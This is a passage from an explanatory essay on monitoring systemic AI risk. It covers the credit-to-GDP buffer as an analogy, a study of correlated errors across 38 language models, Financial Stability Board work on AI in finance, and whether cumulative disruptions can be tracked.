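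| Power to act | National regulators can require banks to hold the buffer | Divided between many authorities, where it exists |

The EU wrote the buffer into law in Directive 2013/36/EU, according to recitals reproduced by Lexaris. Governments could conceivably pass a similar law for AI, and they could start collecting better records now. The lack of past collapses is harder to overcome. Without past collapses to study, nobody could have known that 2 and 10 points were better levels than 5 and 20, or that property prices tend to fall back too early to be a good guide.

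Even the gap doesn't measure everything that Kasirzadeh wants to track. It shows how much debt has built up, but not how closely financial institutions depend on one another, because it leaves out lending between them. The Basel Committee acknowledges that rapid growth in such lending can help losses spread.

### Do different language models fail together?

Using different language models in different sectors reduces the risk of a shared failure only if the models make different mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared all 703 pairs of 38 models to see which fail together.

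They first collected about 190,000 answers to 100 open-ended prompts, with 50 answers per model to each prompt. To compare two models, they used a program that compresses text by exploiting repeated patterns. If C(x) is the compressed length of one answer, C(y) that of another and C(xy) that of both joined together, the distance between them is

(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ the larger of C(x) and C(y)

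If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 together, the distance is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. Answers that share more patterns compress better together and have a smaller distance. The distance also depends on which characters a model tends to use, so Tieman and Markou scrambled each answer, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distances that the scrambled distances did not predict.

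They then gave the models questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each pair of models, they took the cases where at least one was wrong, calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer, and corrected for chance. Suppose two models are each wrong 40% of the time, and two wrong answers to the same question match by chance half the time. If the models err independently, they should give the same wrong answer in 0.16/0.64 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of these cases. An observed rate of 30% would give a corrected score of (30 − 12.5)/(100 − 12.5), or 0.2.

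Pairs of models whose answers had more different patterns shared fewer errors. The corrected score for shared errors fell from 0.167 in the most similar group of pairs to 0.086 in the most different group, which still shared more errors than chance would produce. Similarity in meaning was barely related to the score, which was 0.141 for the pairs whose answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those whose answers were furthest apart.

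After Tieman and Markou controlled for the models' ability and for similarity in meaning, the rank correlation between distance and shared errors was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The estimate was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four. The relationship is also weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in ranks. Its direction depends on the scrambling step, since greater uncorrected distance was associated with slightly more shared errors. Other researchers should repeat the study before regulators rely on this measure.

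Shared errors are easier to use, because a network of monitors could count them without access to the models' inner workings. It would give the same questions to the models that each sector relies on and record how often they make the same mistake. The questions should come from the sectors' real work, since two models that miss the same exam question may not make the same mistakes in a hospital. Tieman and Markou also tested the models without tools or memory, and adding these could make agents built on the models more or less alike.

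### Monitoring AI in finance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, is trying to build AI indicators for one sector, finance. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws partly on a survey with 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. The report covers four vulnerabilities: dependence on a few outside suppliers, markets that move together, cyberattacks, and poorly governed models or data.

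Authorities know far more about the use of AI than about these vulnerabilities. They can count job advertisements or AI-related patent applications, of which the largest American banks have filed more than 1,400 in ten years, but neither count shows what would happen if a model failed. Many authorities survey firms about their suppliers, but only a few collect data on whether AI makes markets move together. That vulnerability is the closest to the correlated failures that Tieman and Markou studied.

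The FSB also found no agreed definition of AI. A bank that modifies a model it bought may report it as the supplier's or as its own, so the same dependence can appear in one bank's figures and be missing from another's. Fewer than half of the authorities collect monitoring data every year, and none collect it more often. A cumulative sum that needs ten readings to detect a moderate shift would take ten years with annual data.

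AI use is growing faster than that. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) cites a Cambridge survey in which 52% of financial respondents said they were using AI agents, though more than half of those were only running pilots. The FSB has proposed non-binding limits on what agents may do without human approval.

By August 2026, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, had written a letter calling AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the global financial system (The Straits Times, *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*). He also warned that one incident could hit many firms at once through shared suppliers (InfoCom, 2026, *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα*). He asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (quoted in Martin,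 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

Regulators can also judge combined risk without an index. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said in July that weaknesses in areas such as government debt, private credit and share prices were more likely than in December to cause trouble at the same time. Such a judgement accounts for interactions that a simple sum would miss, but outsiders can't easily check it or tell what would reverse it.

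The FSB has advantages most other sectors would lack, including members with legal powers and long experience of measuring risk. If it still can't get comparable annual figures on AI, a network covering all of society is a long way off.

### Is the total too complex to track?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that tracking and predicting the cumulative effects of many small disruptions may be impractical or impossible, which would make her hypothesis of little use for managing risk. She replies that the hypothesis's complexity is "a key advantage". She argues that recognising how sectors depend on one another lets people develop more targeted monitoring, although she accepts that this monitoring needs significant development.

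The reply gives a good reason to want this monitoring, but doesn't show that it would work. A more realistic model can also be harder to use. Ten sectors have 90 possible one-way effects on one another, and these might change before anyone could estimate them from annual data.

The credit-to-GDP gap shows that complexity doesn't rule out a simple indicator, and it is a stronger answer than the one Kasirzadeh gives. An economy is also too complex to track in full, yet this crude measure rose before all nine of the very severe crises in the Basel Committee's sample. But economists found it by comparing many candidates across many crises, and there is no similar set of AI-related collapses to search.

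The objection therefore succeeds against the most ambitious part of the proposal, a system that detects when society's total load is near a critical threshold. It is much weaker against monitoring particular connections, because regulators can find out which hospitals and banks use the same AI supplier without predicting when that supplier will fail. Kasirzadeh's reply supports this kind of targeted monitoring.

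They could also run a joint exercise that simulates losing the largest AI supplier for three days, and record how long each sector would take to return to normal. Hospitals, banks and power companies can all measure days to recovery, although a day without power does more harm than a day without online banking. If the supplier's failure would leave hospitals with a two-week backlog, their regulator can require a backup without first agreeing on an index for the whole of society.
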